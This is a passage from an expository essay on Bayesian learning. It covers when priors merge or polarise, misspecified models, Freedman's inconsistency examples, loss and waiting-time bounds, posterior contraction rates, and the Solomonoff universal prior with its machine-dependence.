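In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky suggests a similar remedy for the urn. A learner who starts by giving equal probability to the three accounts of how it was filled can learn whichever is true, with only slightly more evidence. After three reds, she gives 72% to the account in which all the balls had the same unknown chance of being red, 24% to five balls of each colour and 4% to the monkey, so her probability that the next ball is red is 0.65.

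### Merging or polarising

A learner's extreme opinion on one question can cause permanent disagreement about another. Nielsen and Stewart describe a case in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that works as follows. Pat gives a painting a 0.1 probability of being genuine, and Quinn gives it 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the painting. Both give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that either the painting is genuine and the coin lands heads, or it is a fake and the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true only if the painting is genuine, so Pat's probability for the claim falls to 0.1 and Quinn's rises to 0.9. If Pat had started out certain that the painting was a fake and Quinn certain that it was genuine, they would now be certain of opposite answers about the claim too, and no later evidence could change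 that.

In general, two learners move apart on a claim when one thinks the evidence more likely if the claim is true and the other thinks it more likely if the claim is false. In a well-known 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed people the same conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, and those who already disagreed came to disagree more strongly. Nielsen and Stewart show that Bayesians can do the same if they interpret the studies differently, although some psychologists took this response to be plainly irrational.

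Nielsen and Stewart's main theorem concerns the long run and weakens the condition of absolute continuity. Any finite record of data that Pat considers possible must be possible for Quinn, but Pat may give positive probability to some events about infinite sequences to which Quinn gives zero. Pat's prior then splits into two parts. One, with weight δ, is absolutely continuous with respect to Quinn's prior, and the other, with weight 1 − δ, gives probability 1 to an event to which Quinn gives probability zero. They prove that Pat must give probability δ to merging with Quinn and 1 − δ to polarising, meaning that the total variation distance between them tends to 1. Pat cannot coherently expect the distance to settle at 0.6, say, or to fluctuate forever.

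In the earlier example, Pat spread his prior over all chances of heads, while Quinn stopped at 0.5. This fits the pattern, with δ equal to 0.5. When the two polarise here, their forecasts stay different.

But polarising can also be as mild as Ann's failure to match the true process when her prior was smooth. If Pat gives a probability of 0.5 to the chance of heads being exactly 0.7 and otherwise shares Quinn's flat prior, δ is again 0.5, but when they polarise, they both end up forecasting 0.7 for the next toss. The theorem doesn't distinguish this case from the previous one, so we can't use it to work out whether two learners will disagree about anything they could check.

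*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* goes further and argues that even weak merging generically fails. It calls for theories of learning to use evidence about human behaviour to restrict beliefs.

### Hypotheses that predict the same data

Someone else now tosses the coin behind a screen and calls out the results to Ann and Bob. They consider two hypotheses: the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the caller is honest, or it lands heads 30% of the time and the caller reverses every result. Either way, each call has a 70% chance of being "heads", so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the posterior odds never move from the prior odds. If Ann starts with a probability of 0.9 that the caller is honest and Bob starts with 0.1, their probabilities will still be 0.9 and 0.1 after a million calls.

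Statisticians say such hypotheses are not identifiable from the data. Allowing for more kinds of caller creates more of them, since a two-headed coin and a caller who makes random mistakes 30% of the time would also produce 70% "heads". The calls can rule out combinations of coin and caller that predict some other frequency, but they don't change each learner's relative probabilities for the combinations that remain.

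This is compatible with the merging theorems, because Ann and Bob agree completely about future calls. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, stress that agreeing about future observations is different from agreeing about the underlying state of the world, which is often what people care about. An investor, for instance, wants to know what dividend a share will pay, and cares about news only as a guide to that dividend. Ann and Bob could not settle their disagreement by hearing a million calls, but they could settle it by looking behind the screen during one toss.

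### Doubts about what a signal means

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that learners can fail to agree when they have even a slight doubt about how the data relate to the hypotheses. In one of their examples, inspectors look for evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme by testing one site after another for radioactive residue.

In the standard version of the problem, Pat and Quinn both know how reliable the test is. Suppose it comes back positive at 70% of sites if the programme exists and at 30% if it does not. Each positive result multiplies the odds of a programme by 7/3, and each negative one divides them by 7/3. Both learners will become certain that there is a programme if more than half of the results are positive in the long run, even if 99% are, which neither hypothesis can plausibly explain. They would attribute the excess to chance and still expect 70% at future sites. Acemoglu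 and colleagues find this unrealistic, since someone who found residue in every building in the country would start to suspect the test.

Now suppose that Pat and Quinn allow for a small chance that the test is uninformative. Pat gives a probability of 0.99 that it works properly, in which case he expects the long-run frequency of positives to be within half a percentage point of 70% if there is a programme, or of 30% if there is not. He gives the other 0.01 to the test being uninformative, in which case the frequency could be anything from 0% to 100%, whether or not there is a programme. Quinn thinks the same, except that her figures are 72% and 28%. Pat starts with a probability of 1/3 that the programme exists, and Quinn starts with 2/3.

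After enough tests, both know the long-run frequency, and how far each updates depends on how strongly they expected that frequency under the two hypotheses. At a frequency of 70%, Pat's density is 99.01 if there is a programme and 0.01 if there is not, so his odds on a programme rise by a factor of 9,901. Quinn's density is 0.01 under both hypotheses, because 70% is outside the ranges she expected from a working test. She decides the test is uninformative and goes back to her prior.

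| Long-run share of positives | Pat's final probability of a programme | Quinn's final probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | nearly 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 72% | 0.33 | nearly 1 | 0.67 |
| 30% | nearly 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 28% | 0.33 | nearly 0 | 0.33 |
| Outside all four ranges | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The gap is about a third or more whatever happens. Pat is 99% sure that he will learn the truth and that Quinn will not, and Quinn is equally sure of the reverse.

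Making the doubts smaller doesn't remove the disagreement. Pat and Quinn could each give the test a one-in-a-million chance of being uninformative, expect frequencies within ranges a millionth wide, and differ by only two millionths about where those ranges lie. The final gap would still be about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and signals, there are always models close to the standard one in which disagreement like this persists, however the signals work.

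Pat and Quinn will still agree for a while before they disagree permanently. If 70 of the first 100 results are positive, Pat gives the programme a probability of 0.998 and Quinn gives it 0.999, because 100 results are too few to distinguish 70% from 72%. After 100,000 results with the same share of positives, Quinn has noticed the discrepancy and returned to 0.67. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this period of agreement can be arbitrarily long if the doubts are small enough. The standard model may therefore be a good approximation for a learner with limited data, even though its prediction for infinite data is wrong.

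The theorem also shows only that some small doubts prevent agreement. Whether a particular kind does depends on how quickly a learner's density falls as the frequency moves away from the value she expects. If it falls as fast as a normal distribution, disagreement disappears as the doubts shrink, but if it falls only as a power of the distance, some disagreement can remain. Suppose two learners begin at even odds, expect frequencies of 60% and 80% if the programme exists, and have densities that fall with the square of the distance. Each then expects a final gap of about 0.2, however small the doubts. If they instead expect 70% and 71%, the expected gap is less than 0.001. A large disagreement between learners who expect almost the same frequency therefore requires something like the sharp-edged ranges in the table, which real learners may not have.

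### When every hypothesis is wrong

Misspecification means that the process generating the data is not among the hypotheses the learner considers. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, regards this as normal in applied statistics, where a model almost never describes exactly how the data arose. In a model with finitely many parameters, more data will reduce the influence of the prior but will generally not correct a wrong model.

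In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that in such cases, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much better the true process predicts the data than the hypothesis does, in average bits per observation.

Two learners with different wrong models can therefore become certain of different things. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Pat considers only 0.2 and 0.8 as the chance of heads, and Quinn considers only 0.4 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.55 bits for 0.2 and 0.15 bits for 0.8, so Pat approaches certainty in 0.8 as the tosses accumulate. The divergence is 0.12 bits for 0.4 and 0.45 bits for 0.9, so Quinn approaches certainty in 0.4.

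If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, a learner may never settle on either. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. Each head adds two bits of evidence for 0.8 and each tail takes two away, so the total wanders at random. After 10,000 tosses, there is about an 80% chance that the odds favour one of the hypotheses by more than 2^50 to 1. The learner will keep switching between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

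A wrong model can also make a learner overconfident about a correct estimate. Suppose a clerk records each toss twice and the learner takes the records for separate tosses. Her estimate of the chance of heads will approach the right value, but she will think she has twice as much evidence as she does. One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

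The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the power w is the learning rate. In the clerk's case, w = 1/2 exactly cancels the double counting, but in real problems nobody knows the right value in advance.

Grünwald and van Ommen tested this idea on a much harder problem. Their learner predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of up to 50 input variables plus random noise, and assumes that the noise has the same variance throughout. In the simulated data, only four of the inputs matter and the noise varies. About half of the observations have no noise, and their inputs and outcome are all exactly zero. These points should be easy because they lie exactly on the relationship the learner is trying to find. One of the learner's hypotheses also has the correct weights.

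Standard Bayesian inference performed very well when the noise really was constant. With the mixed data, it put most of its probability on models with many irrelevant inputs. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis in the set, and it recovered only with far more data. This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over hypotheses. An average of several poor hypotheses can give the observed data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, even if the average predicts the outcome with larger squared errors. The posterior can then stay spread over the poor hypotheses for a long time.

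Their repair, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data. The version closest to this reasoning goes through the observations in order for each of several candidate rates and measures how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next observation. A random draw does badly if the posterior is spread over poor hypotheses, so the method then selects a lower rate. On the mixed data, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as it did when the model was correct, roughly as expected when half the observations carry little information. These simulations used data designed to cause trouble, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to learn how often the problem arises in practice.

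Jewson describes other repairs, which replace the likelihood with a different measure of fit, often one less sensitive to outliers. But when the model is wrong, which hypothesis fits best can depend on the measure, so two learners with the same model, prior and data could still reach different conclusions if they measure fit differently.

### Infinitely many parameters

In 1963, David Freedman found that a Bayesian can converge to the wrong answer even if her prior gives positive probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. This can happen when she has infinitely many parameters to learn, such as the probabilities of infinitely many possible outcomes.

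For example, a learner might repeatedly count how many tosses a coin takes to land heads. The coin is fair, so a count of v has probability 1/2^v. She puts most of her prior on the wrong hypothesis that the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and spreads the rest over hypotheses numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hypothesis k matches the fair coin except that counts above k never occur, and their probability is added to that of a count of 1. With a large enough k, this hypothesis is as close to the truth as one likes, but she gives it a prior probability of only 1 in 2^(4^k), which falls extremely fast as k increases.

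After 1,000 counts, the largest will typically be about 10, which rules out every nearly right hypothesis with a smaller k. The remaining nearly right hypotheses began with a combined probability of about 1 in 2^1,048,576. The data favour them over the wrong hypothesis by only about 415 bits, far too little to make up the difference. More data widens the gap, because doubling the number of counts doubles the evidence but also raises the largest count by about 1, which quadruples the number of bits needed. The learner therefore becomes certain that the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

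Freedman showed in 1965 that for typical combinations of prior and true distribution over infinitely many outcomes, the posterior never settles down, where "typical" has the topological sense that Belot later used. As with Belot's argument, it is doubtful that this should worry a learner much, since nobody picks a prior because it is topologically typical.

Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 example is harder to dismiss because its prior looks reasonable. A scientist measures an unknown quantity with errors whose distribution is unknown but symmetric around zero. She has a smooth prior for the quantity and a standard kind of prior for the error distribution. For some true error distributions, her estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values, however many measurements she takes.

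The usual reply is that a careful choice of prior avoids these failures. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition that is sufficient for this. The prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses within any Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small, and the data must be able to distinguish the truth from hypotheses that are not close to it. The coin learner's prior fails the first part because all her nearly right hypotheses rule out counts that do occur, which makes their divergence from the truth infinite. If she moved even one millionth of her prior to the hypothesis that the coin is fair, that hypothesis would usually become more probable than the wrong one within about 100 counts. Statisticians have shown that some widely used priors, including ones that model an unknown density as a mixture of many normal distributions, satisfy Schwartz's condition for a broad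 range of possible truths.

Even a finite problem can keep a learner from converging for a very long time. A commenter on *Inductive Bias* makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky, who argues, roughly, that all real problems are finite. The coin example supports the commenter: if the learner records every count above 20 as 20, she will eventually find the truth, but it will take her more than two trillion counts.

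### What a broader set of hypotheses would change

A learner who spreads her probability over a very wide range of hypotheses is unlikely to get stuck like the one who was sure that every toss was fair, because she can shift it among them as evidence comes in. But when there are infinitely many possible sequences, she can't give positive probability to everything that someone else might. Nielsen and Stewart point out that in large enough spaces there is no prior with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous.

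Breadth also makes misspecification less likely, though Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified. If the truth is still missing, a broader set can be worse than a narrow one. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100, a learner who was right about the noise was not noticeably affected, but one who was wrong about it took much longer to recover. Their results suggest, but do not prove, that she would never recover if there were no limit on the number of inputs. Grünwald and John Langford proved a similar result for a more artificial problem in 2007.

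Considering more possibilities does not settle a disagreement when the rival hypotheses predict the same data. Each new theory about the caller behind the screen gives Ann and Bob another way to explain the same calls. Considering more possibilities can even create disagreement. Pat and Quinn disagree about the weapons programme only because they stopped ruling out frequencies they did not expect, and they would have agreed under the narrower standard model. The failures that Freedman found are also a risk of very broad models, since they affect only learners with infinitely many parameters. Those learners can avoid the failures by meeting Schwartz's condition.

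A very broad learner is therefore most likely to go on disagreeing with others about things the data do not reveal directly. Pat and Quinn will eventually make nearly the same forecasts of how many sites will test positive, so their disagreement does not matter to anyone who needs only those forecasts. But a government that has to decide whether the programme exists will get different answers from them.

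## How much data does it take to overcome a poor prior?

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not specify how quickly opinions merge. When the truth is among a learner's hypotheses, we can calculate how much worse she does with a poor prior, and the most basic result takes a few lines of algebra.

### A limit on the total loss

Suppose a forecaster loses log2(1/p) bits after each observation, where p is the probability she gave to what happened. She loses nothing if p was 1, one bit if it was 1/2 and two bits if it was 1/4. We compare the losses of a Bayesian learner who gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of w with those of someone who knew from the start which hypothesis was true.

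Multiplying together a forecaster's probabilities for each observation in turn gives the probability she assigned in advance to the whole sequence. Logarithms turn products into sums, so her total loss is log2(1/P), where P is that probability. Let T be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the same sequence. The learner's P is an average over all her hypotheses, weighted by her prior:

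P = w × T + contributions from the other hypotheses

Those contributions cannot be negative, so P is at least w × T. Taking logarithms gives:

log2(1/P) ≤ log2(1/T) + log2(1/w)

The left side is the learner's total loss, and log2(1/T) is the total loss of the person who knew the truth. The learner therefore loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than that person, however much data there is.

Bayes' rule also gives her exact extra loss. Her posterior for the true hypothesis is w × T / P, so the extra loss is log2(posterior / w), the number of times her probability for the truth has doubled. That probability can't exceed 1, so the extra loss can't exceed log2(1/w). For the sceptic who started at 100 to 1 against the weighted coin, w is 1/101 and the limit is 6.66 bits. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, she has lost 6.62 bits, so her prior can add almost nothing more to her loss.

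*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same derivation, which holds for any sequence of data. It does not assume that the hypothesis is true, so even a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong stays within log2(1/w) bits of the best one on her list. The bound applies only to log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner, whose model was wrong, did badly on squared error for a long time.

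If the learner spreads her prior evenly over N hypotheses, the ceiling on her extra loss is log2(N) bits, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows. Someone with a million equally plausible hypotheses can therefore lose about 20 bits, the same as someone who starts with million-to-one odds against the truth. An infinite list of hypotheses has no common ceiling, because the prior weights must shrink towards zero along the list. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that even the best prior for a set of hypotheses can leave an unbounded extra loss.

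In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter uses the bound to limit the number of bad forecasts. The expected number of forecasts in which the learner's probability is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε², where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and ln is the natural logarithm. With w at one in a million and ε at 0.1, that is about 1,400 forecasts. If the true hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty and the learner only has to name what comes next, Hutter's bound is about 28 mistakes for the same w. The same reasoning underlies the best-known defence of the universal prior, which gives weight to every computable hypothesis.

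These limits don't determine when the losses occur. If the true hypothesis and its rivals make the same predictions about the first million observations, the learner loses nothing on those observations but may lose the full amount the limits allow afterwards.

### Waiting time

To get a date, we also need to know how quickly evidence arrives. Suppose a learner thinks that a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and gives odds of a million to one that it is fair. In fact it is the 60% coin. Her odds against the truth amount to log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A head gives her log2(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits in favour of the truth, and a tail takes away 0.322. The average toss gives her 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322, or about 0.029 bits. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. Dividing one number by the other gives the waiting time:

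observations needed ≈ bits of prior odds against the truth / bits of evidence per observation

For this coin, the typical learner reaches even odds after about 690 tosses. The table gives the same calculation for other coins. In each case, the learner starts at a million to one in favour of a fair coin, and her only alternative hypothesis is the true chance of heads.

| True chance of heads | Bits per toss | Tosses to reach even odds | Further tosses to reach 99% |
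|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.00029 | 69,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 690 | 230 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 170 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 38 | 12 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 20 | 7 |

The number of tosses needed depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so starting at a billion to one instead of a million to one adds just 340 tosses for the 60% coin. The similarity of the hypotheses matters much more. The evidence per toss is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the true chance and 0.5. If the true chance is 0.51 instead of 0.60, that difference is a tenth as large, and overcoming the same prior takes about a hundred times as many tosses.

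For most of the wait, the learner's belief barely seems to change. After 345 tosses of the 60% coin, she has typically gathered half the evidence she needs to reach even odds, yet she still gives the truth only one chance in a thousand. Another 345 tosses bring her to even odds, and 230 more to near certainty. Someone who checked on her at the halfway point could easily conclude that the data had no effect on her.

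The figure of 690 is also only an average. The evidence fluctuates from toss to toss, and the time at which a learner first reaches even odds has a standard deviation of about 260 tosses. We should allow about 1,300 tosses to be 95% sure that she favours the truth. According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Savage noted in 1954 that the central limit theorem, which describes such fluctuations, could be used to extend his convergence result.

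### The cost of each parameter

Ann's smooth prior gives probability zero to a chance of heads of exactly 0.7, so for her the ceiling of log2(1/w) is infinite. She can still learn with little extra loss, because values very close to 0.7 give nearly the same predictions. After n tosses, she can't reliably tell apart two chances of heads that differ by much less than 1/√n, so we can treat all the values within about 1/√n of the truth as a single hypothesis. A smooth prior gives that hypothesis a weight proportional to 1/√n, which makes the extra loss log2(√n), or ½ log2(n) bits, plus a constant that depends on the height of the prior there.

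The calculation for Ann supports this. Compared with someone who forecast a 0.7 chance of heads from the start, she loses 3.1 bits over 100 tosses with 70 heads, 6.4 bits over 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, and 9.8 bits over a million tosses with 700,000 heads. Each hundredfold increase in the number of tosses adds about 3.3 bits, which is half of log2(100).

Bob's poor prior adds a fixed amount to this growing loss, eventually putting him 112 bits behind Ann. He is 57 bits behind by the hundredth toss.

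If a model has d parameters, each adds ½ log2(n) bits, for a total of about (d/2) log2(n). With a thousand parameters and a million observations, that is about 10,000 bits. A poor prior that adds 20 bits for one parameter would barely change this total, but an equally poor prior on every parameter would add 20,000 bits.

The formula also implies that after n observations, a learner with d parameters has an extra loss of about 0.72 × d/n bits on the next one. A learner with a thousand parameters therefore needs a thousand times as much data as a learner with one to forecast equally well. This holds for smooth models with far more observations than parameters, and it does not carry over directly to large neural networks.

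### When the prior changes the rate

In the cases so far, a bad prior only delays the learner, who then improves as fast as anyone else with the same model. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, study nonparametric problems where this is no longer true, because the learner is estimating a whole distribution or curve that no finite list of parameters describes.

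Suppose a researcher wants to know how a drug's effect varies with the dose, and the true curve could have any shape. Her posterior contracts at a rate ε(n) if, after n observations, nearly all of its probability lies on curves within some fixed multiple of ε(n) of the truth. The waiting-time argument gives a rough estimate of this rate. Evidence against a curve at distance ε from the truth accumulates at about ε² bits per observation, just as the evidence from the coin depended on the square of the difference. If the prior gives total weight w(ε) to the curves within ε of the truth, the researcher needs about log(1/w(ε))/ε² observations to get that close.

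Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart proved a general theorem of this kind in 2000. It also requires nearly all of the prior to lie on a set of curves that is not too rich, since otherwise some wrong curve would fit the noise.

With d parameters, w(ε) shrinks like ε^d, so log(1/w(ε)) grows slowly as ε shrinks, and the error falls at about 1/√n for every reasonable prior. When the unknown is a curve, log(1/w(ε)) can grow as a power of 1/ε, and the power depends on the prior. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, work this out for priors built from Brownian motion, the jagged path of a randomly jostled particle. A curve's smoothness is roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, with fractions allowed. Brownian paths have smoothness 1/2, and integrating them raises it to 3/2.

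| Prior | Smoothness of the true curve | Contraction rate | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion | 1/2 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as much |
| Brownian motion | 3/2 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as much |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 3/2 | n^(−3/8) | 460 times as much |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 1/2 | n^(−1/8) | 100 million times as much |

A learner with the Brownian prior gains nothing when the truth is smoother than she expected, because the data can't smooth out the roughness of her prior. If the truth is rougher than the prior, the guaranteed rate gets worse, as the last row shows. All four combinations still converge to the truth. But when the true curve has smoothness 3/2, the ratio of the Brownian learner's data needs to those of the learner whose prior matches grows by a factor of about 22 with each tenfold cut in error, so no fixed head start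 would make up for the difference.

If the true smoothness is β, the best rate that any method can guarantee is n^(−β/(2β+1)), and *Bayesian adaptation* (2014) explains that no posterior can contract faster. The matched priors in the table reach this rate. In practice a learner rarely knows β, but *Convergence rates for posterior distributions and adaptive estimation* shows how to construct priors that reach the same rate without it. The first bound in this section suggests why such priors are worth trying. If a learner divides her prior equally among ten levels of smoothness, her total loss exceeds that of the best level by at most log2(10), or 3.3 bits, whereas she may need many times as much data if she commits to the wrong level.

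If a learner assumes only smoothness, even the best possible rate can be too slow to be useful. Goyal and Póczos give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each image has more than 150,000 pixel values, though by one estimate the images vary in at most 19 independent directions. A learner who assumes only moderate smoothness can guarantee a rate of n^(−2/23) when reproducing the distribution of these images. At that rate, she would need over 10^11 times as much data to reduce her error tenfold.

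They propose "sparse" priors instead, which concentrate on well-separated clusters of distributions. The average error then shrinks roughly as √(k/n), where k measures how spread out the prior is, so a tenfold improvement takes only about a hundred times the data. They infer from published measurements that image generators improve at about n^(−0.54) on a common quality score, and take this as evidence that something similar happens in practice.

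However, that score differs from the distance in their theorem, which assumes that the learner knows the prior from which the distribution was drawn. The theorem also averages over that prior, while the slower rate is for the worst case. The comparison therefore shows how much a learner could gain from assuming the right kind of structure, but not that actual image generators have sparse priors. The gain is far larger than any delay in the coin examples.

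### The short run

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman objected that the limit theorems imply nothing about the short run, where all actual inquiry takes place. He is right as a matter of logic, because two learners who are certain to agree in the limit can still disagree almost completely after any given finite number of observations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives theorems with explicit finite bounds, including one for experiments that could refute a false hypothesis outright. Suppose that in each of m independent experiments, the true hypothesis gives a probability of at least δ to some outcome that is impossible under its rival. The chance that the evidence refutes the rival is then at least 1 − (1 − δ)^m. With 19 experiments and a δ of 10%, that is 86%. For example, if protons decay very rarely, watching enough of them could refute a theory on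 which they never decay. The size of the prior odds makes no difference here, because a single decay reduces the rival's probability to zero.

When no outcome is decisive, after n observations the likelihood ratio of the false hypothesis to the true one is below any chosen level with probability at least 1 − ψ/n. The value of ψ depends on the chosen level and on how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ, and it can be calculated in advance. In both theorems the probabilities come from the hypotheses themselves, and neither theorem relies on the learner's prior or on countable additivity. The objection that a Bayesian's certainty of convergence reflects only her own beliefs therefore does not apply.

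*Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact* (Ley, Reinert and Swan, 2015) calculates how far a prior has moved the posterior at a given sample size. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. Its formula for coin tosses compares any Beta prior with a flat one, so it applies directly to Bob and Ann. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the distance between the two posteriors is between 0.30 and 0.47. After 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, it is between 0.006 and 0.008. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (2018) extends the method to any two priors, but *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)* (2020) calls the extension to several parameters "highly non-trivial".

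The amount of data needed to overcome a poor prior depends on how agreement is measured. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their posteriors is still 0.23 and would take about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

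These results answer Earman whenever someone can specify the hypotheses and limit how extreme the priors are. If nobody's odds against the 60% coin are worse than a million to one, an experimenter can plan for about 910 tosses, which on average will bring the most sceptical person to 99% confidence in it. Without such a limit, no number of tosses is enough to convince everyone. Even with one, no number is enough for every possible bias, since the coin's chance of heads might be as close to 0.5 as 0.5001. The learner also can't calculate how long she will have to wait, because that depends on the prior weight she gave to the true hypothesis, and she doesn't yet know which one is true.

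## Does a prior over all computable hypotheses make the starting point unimportant?

A learner who leaves the truth off her list of hypotheses may never find it, and one who gives it a tiny prior weight may take a long time to find it. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that seems to deal with both problems. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer could work out, and it sets the weights by a general rule instead of personal opinion.

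### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and a fixed set of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other if their input begins with a suitable description of it. An ordinary computer does something similar when it runs an interpreter for a new programming language.

Suppose a universal machine reads a tape of 0s and 1s and prints another string of 0s and 1s, which stands for the learner's observations. Fill the tape by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of length L then appears at the start with probability 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its chances. The universal prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

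M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. Regular strings get a high probability because short programs print them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. "One thousand 9s in a row" describes the first completely, but the second usually has no description much shorter than its digits, which take about 3,300 bits. A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

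To predict the next bit, the learner discards every program that contradicts the data and takes a weighted average of the others' predictions. Suppose that after 010101 only three programs remain. A 10-bit program predicts 0, and programs of 13 and 15 bits predict 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 4 : 1, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 32/37, or 0.86. In reality, infinitely many programs always remain. The learner can also treat each computable probability distribution as a hypothesis with weight 2^−K, which allows for coin flips and other chance processes. The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

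### The convergence bound

The universal prior gives a true process of complexity K a weight of 2^−K, so the log2(1/w) limit on the learner's extra loss comes to K bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits Solomonoff with a matching result from 1978 about squared error, which in its modern form is:

expected total squared error ≤ K × ln 2

The error of one forecast is the squared difference between the learner's probability and the true one, summed over the possible outcomes. If the truth takes 100 bits to describe, the total error over an endless series of forecasts is at most 69. Hutter's bound on bad forecasts then implies that the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is no more than about 6,900.

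This holds for every computable process at once. The *Treatise* argues that these processes include essentially anything science might study, since a model with precise rules is in effect a program. The limit is usually unknown, though, because no algorithm can compute K in general.

### Translating between machines

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose Pat and Quinn use different universal machines. Pat can run any of Quinn's programs by putting a translator in front of it, and if the translator has c bits, then:

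K on Pat's machine ≤ K on Quinn's machine + c

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines and stays the same for every program. Quinn has a translator in the other direction, perhaps of a different length.

The theorem also connects their priors. With probability 2^−c, Pat's random tape begins with the translator, and his machine then behaves exactly like Quinn's. His probability for any event is therefore at least 2^−c times hers. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the two priors as staying within constant factors of each other. Each prior is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem both learners are certain that they will merge.

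Suppose c is 1,000 bits, the size of a 125-character program. Pat's total log loss can exceed Quinn's by at most 1,000 bits, however long they watch. If the truth takes 100 bits to describe on Quinn's machine, it takes at most 1,100 on Pat's, so the limit on total squared error is 69 for Quinn and could be as high as 762 for Pat.

However, the theorem barely constrains the probabilities of a short string. Pat's and Quinn's probabilities for the same 20 bits may differ by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. Quinn can be nearly certain that the next bit will be 1 while Pat is nearly certain it will be 0. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that invariance is "a long way from" two such priors making the same predictions, and reports that many people see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

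### How to make an absurd hypothesis simple

Suppose the shortest program for "heads forever" is 20 bits long on Quinn's machine. Pat's machine copies its input to its output, unless the input begins with a particular 1,000-bit password, in which case it runs the rest as one of Quinn's programs. Pat's machine is universal because it can run any program placed after the password. But random input nearly always produces random output, so Pat starts out almost certain that he is watching a fair coin.

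Pat and Quinn both watch a two-headed coin. Quinn can lose at most 20 bits in total, so she gives heads a probability of a half or less at most 20 times. Pat's weight on the fair coin halves with each head, but his weight on "heads for ever" started at 2^−1020, so he gives heads a probability of about a half for roughly the first thousand tosses, then changes his mind within about ten. They converge, but Pat takes about fifty times as long.

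A machine can also give a large weight to one absurd hypothesis, such as that the coin will land heads 100 times and tails ever after. One such machine starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints that sequence, and if it is 1, the machine runs the rest of the tape as one of Quinn's programs. The absurd hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, and "heads for ever" has 2^−21. After 100 heads, a learner with this machine gives odds of about a million to one that the next toss will be tails.

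The translator from Quinn's machine is one bit long, so this learner can never end up more than one bit behind Quinn. She predicted the first 100 heads so confidently that she was 19 bits ahead of Quinn. If the 101st toss also lands heads, she loses 20 bits on it. So even with a constant this small, she can still make a disastrous forecast at the moment someone relies on it.

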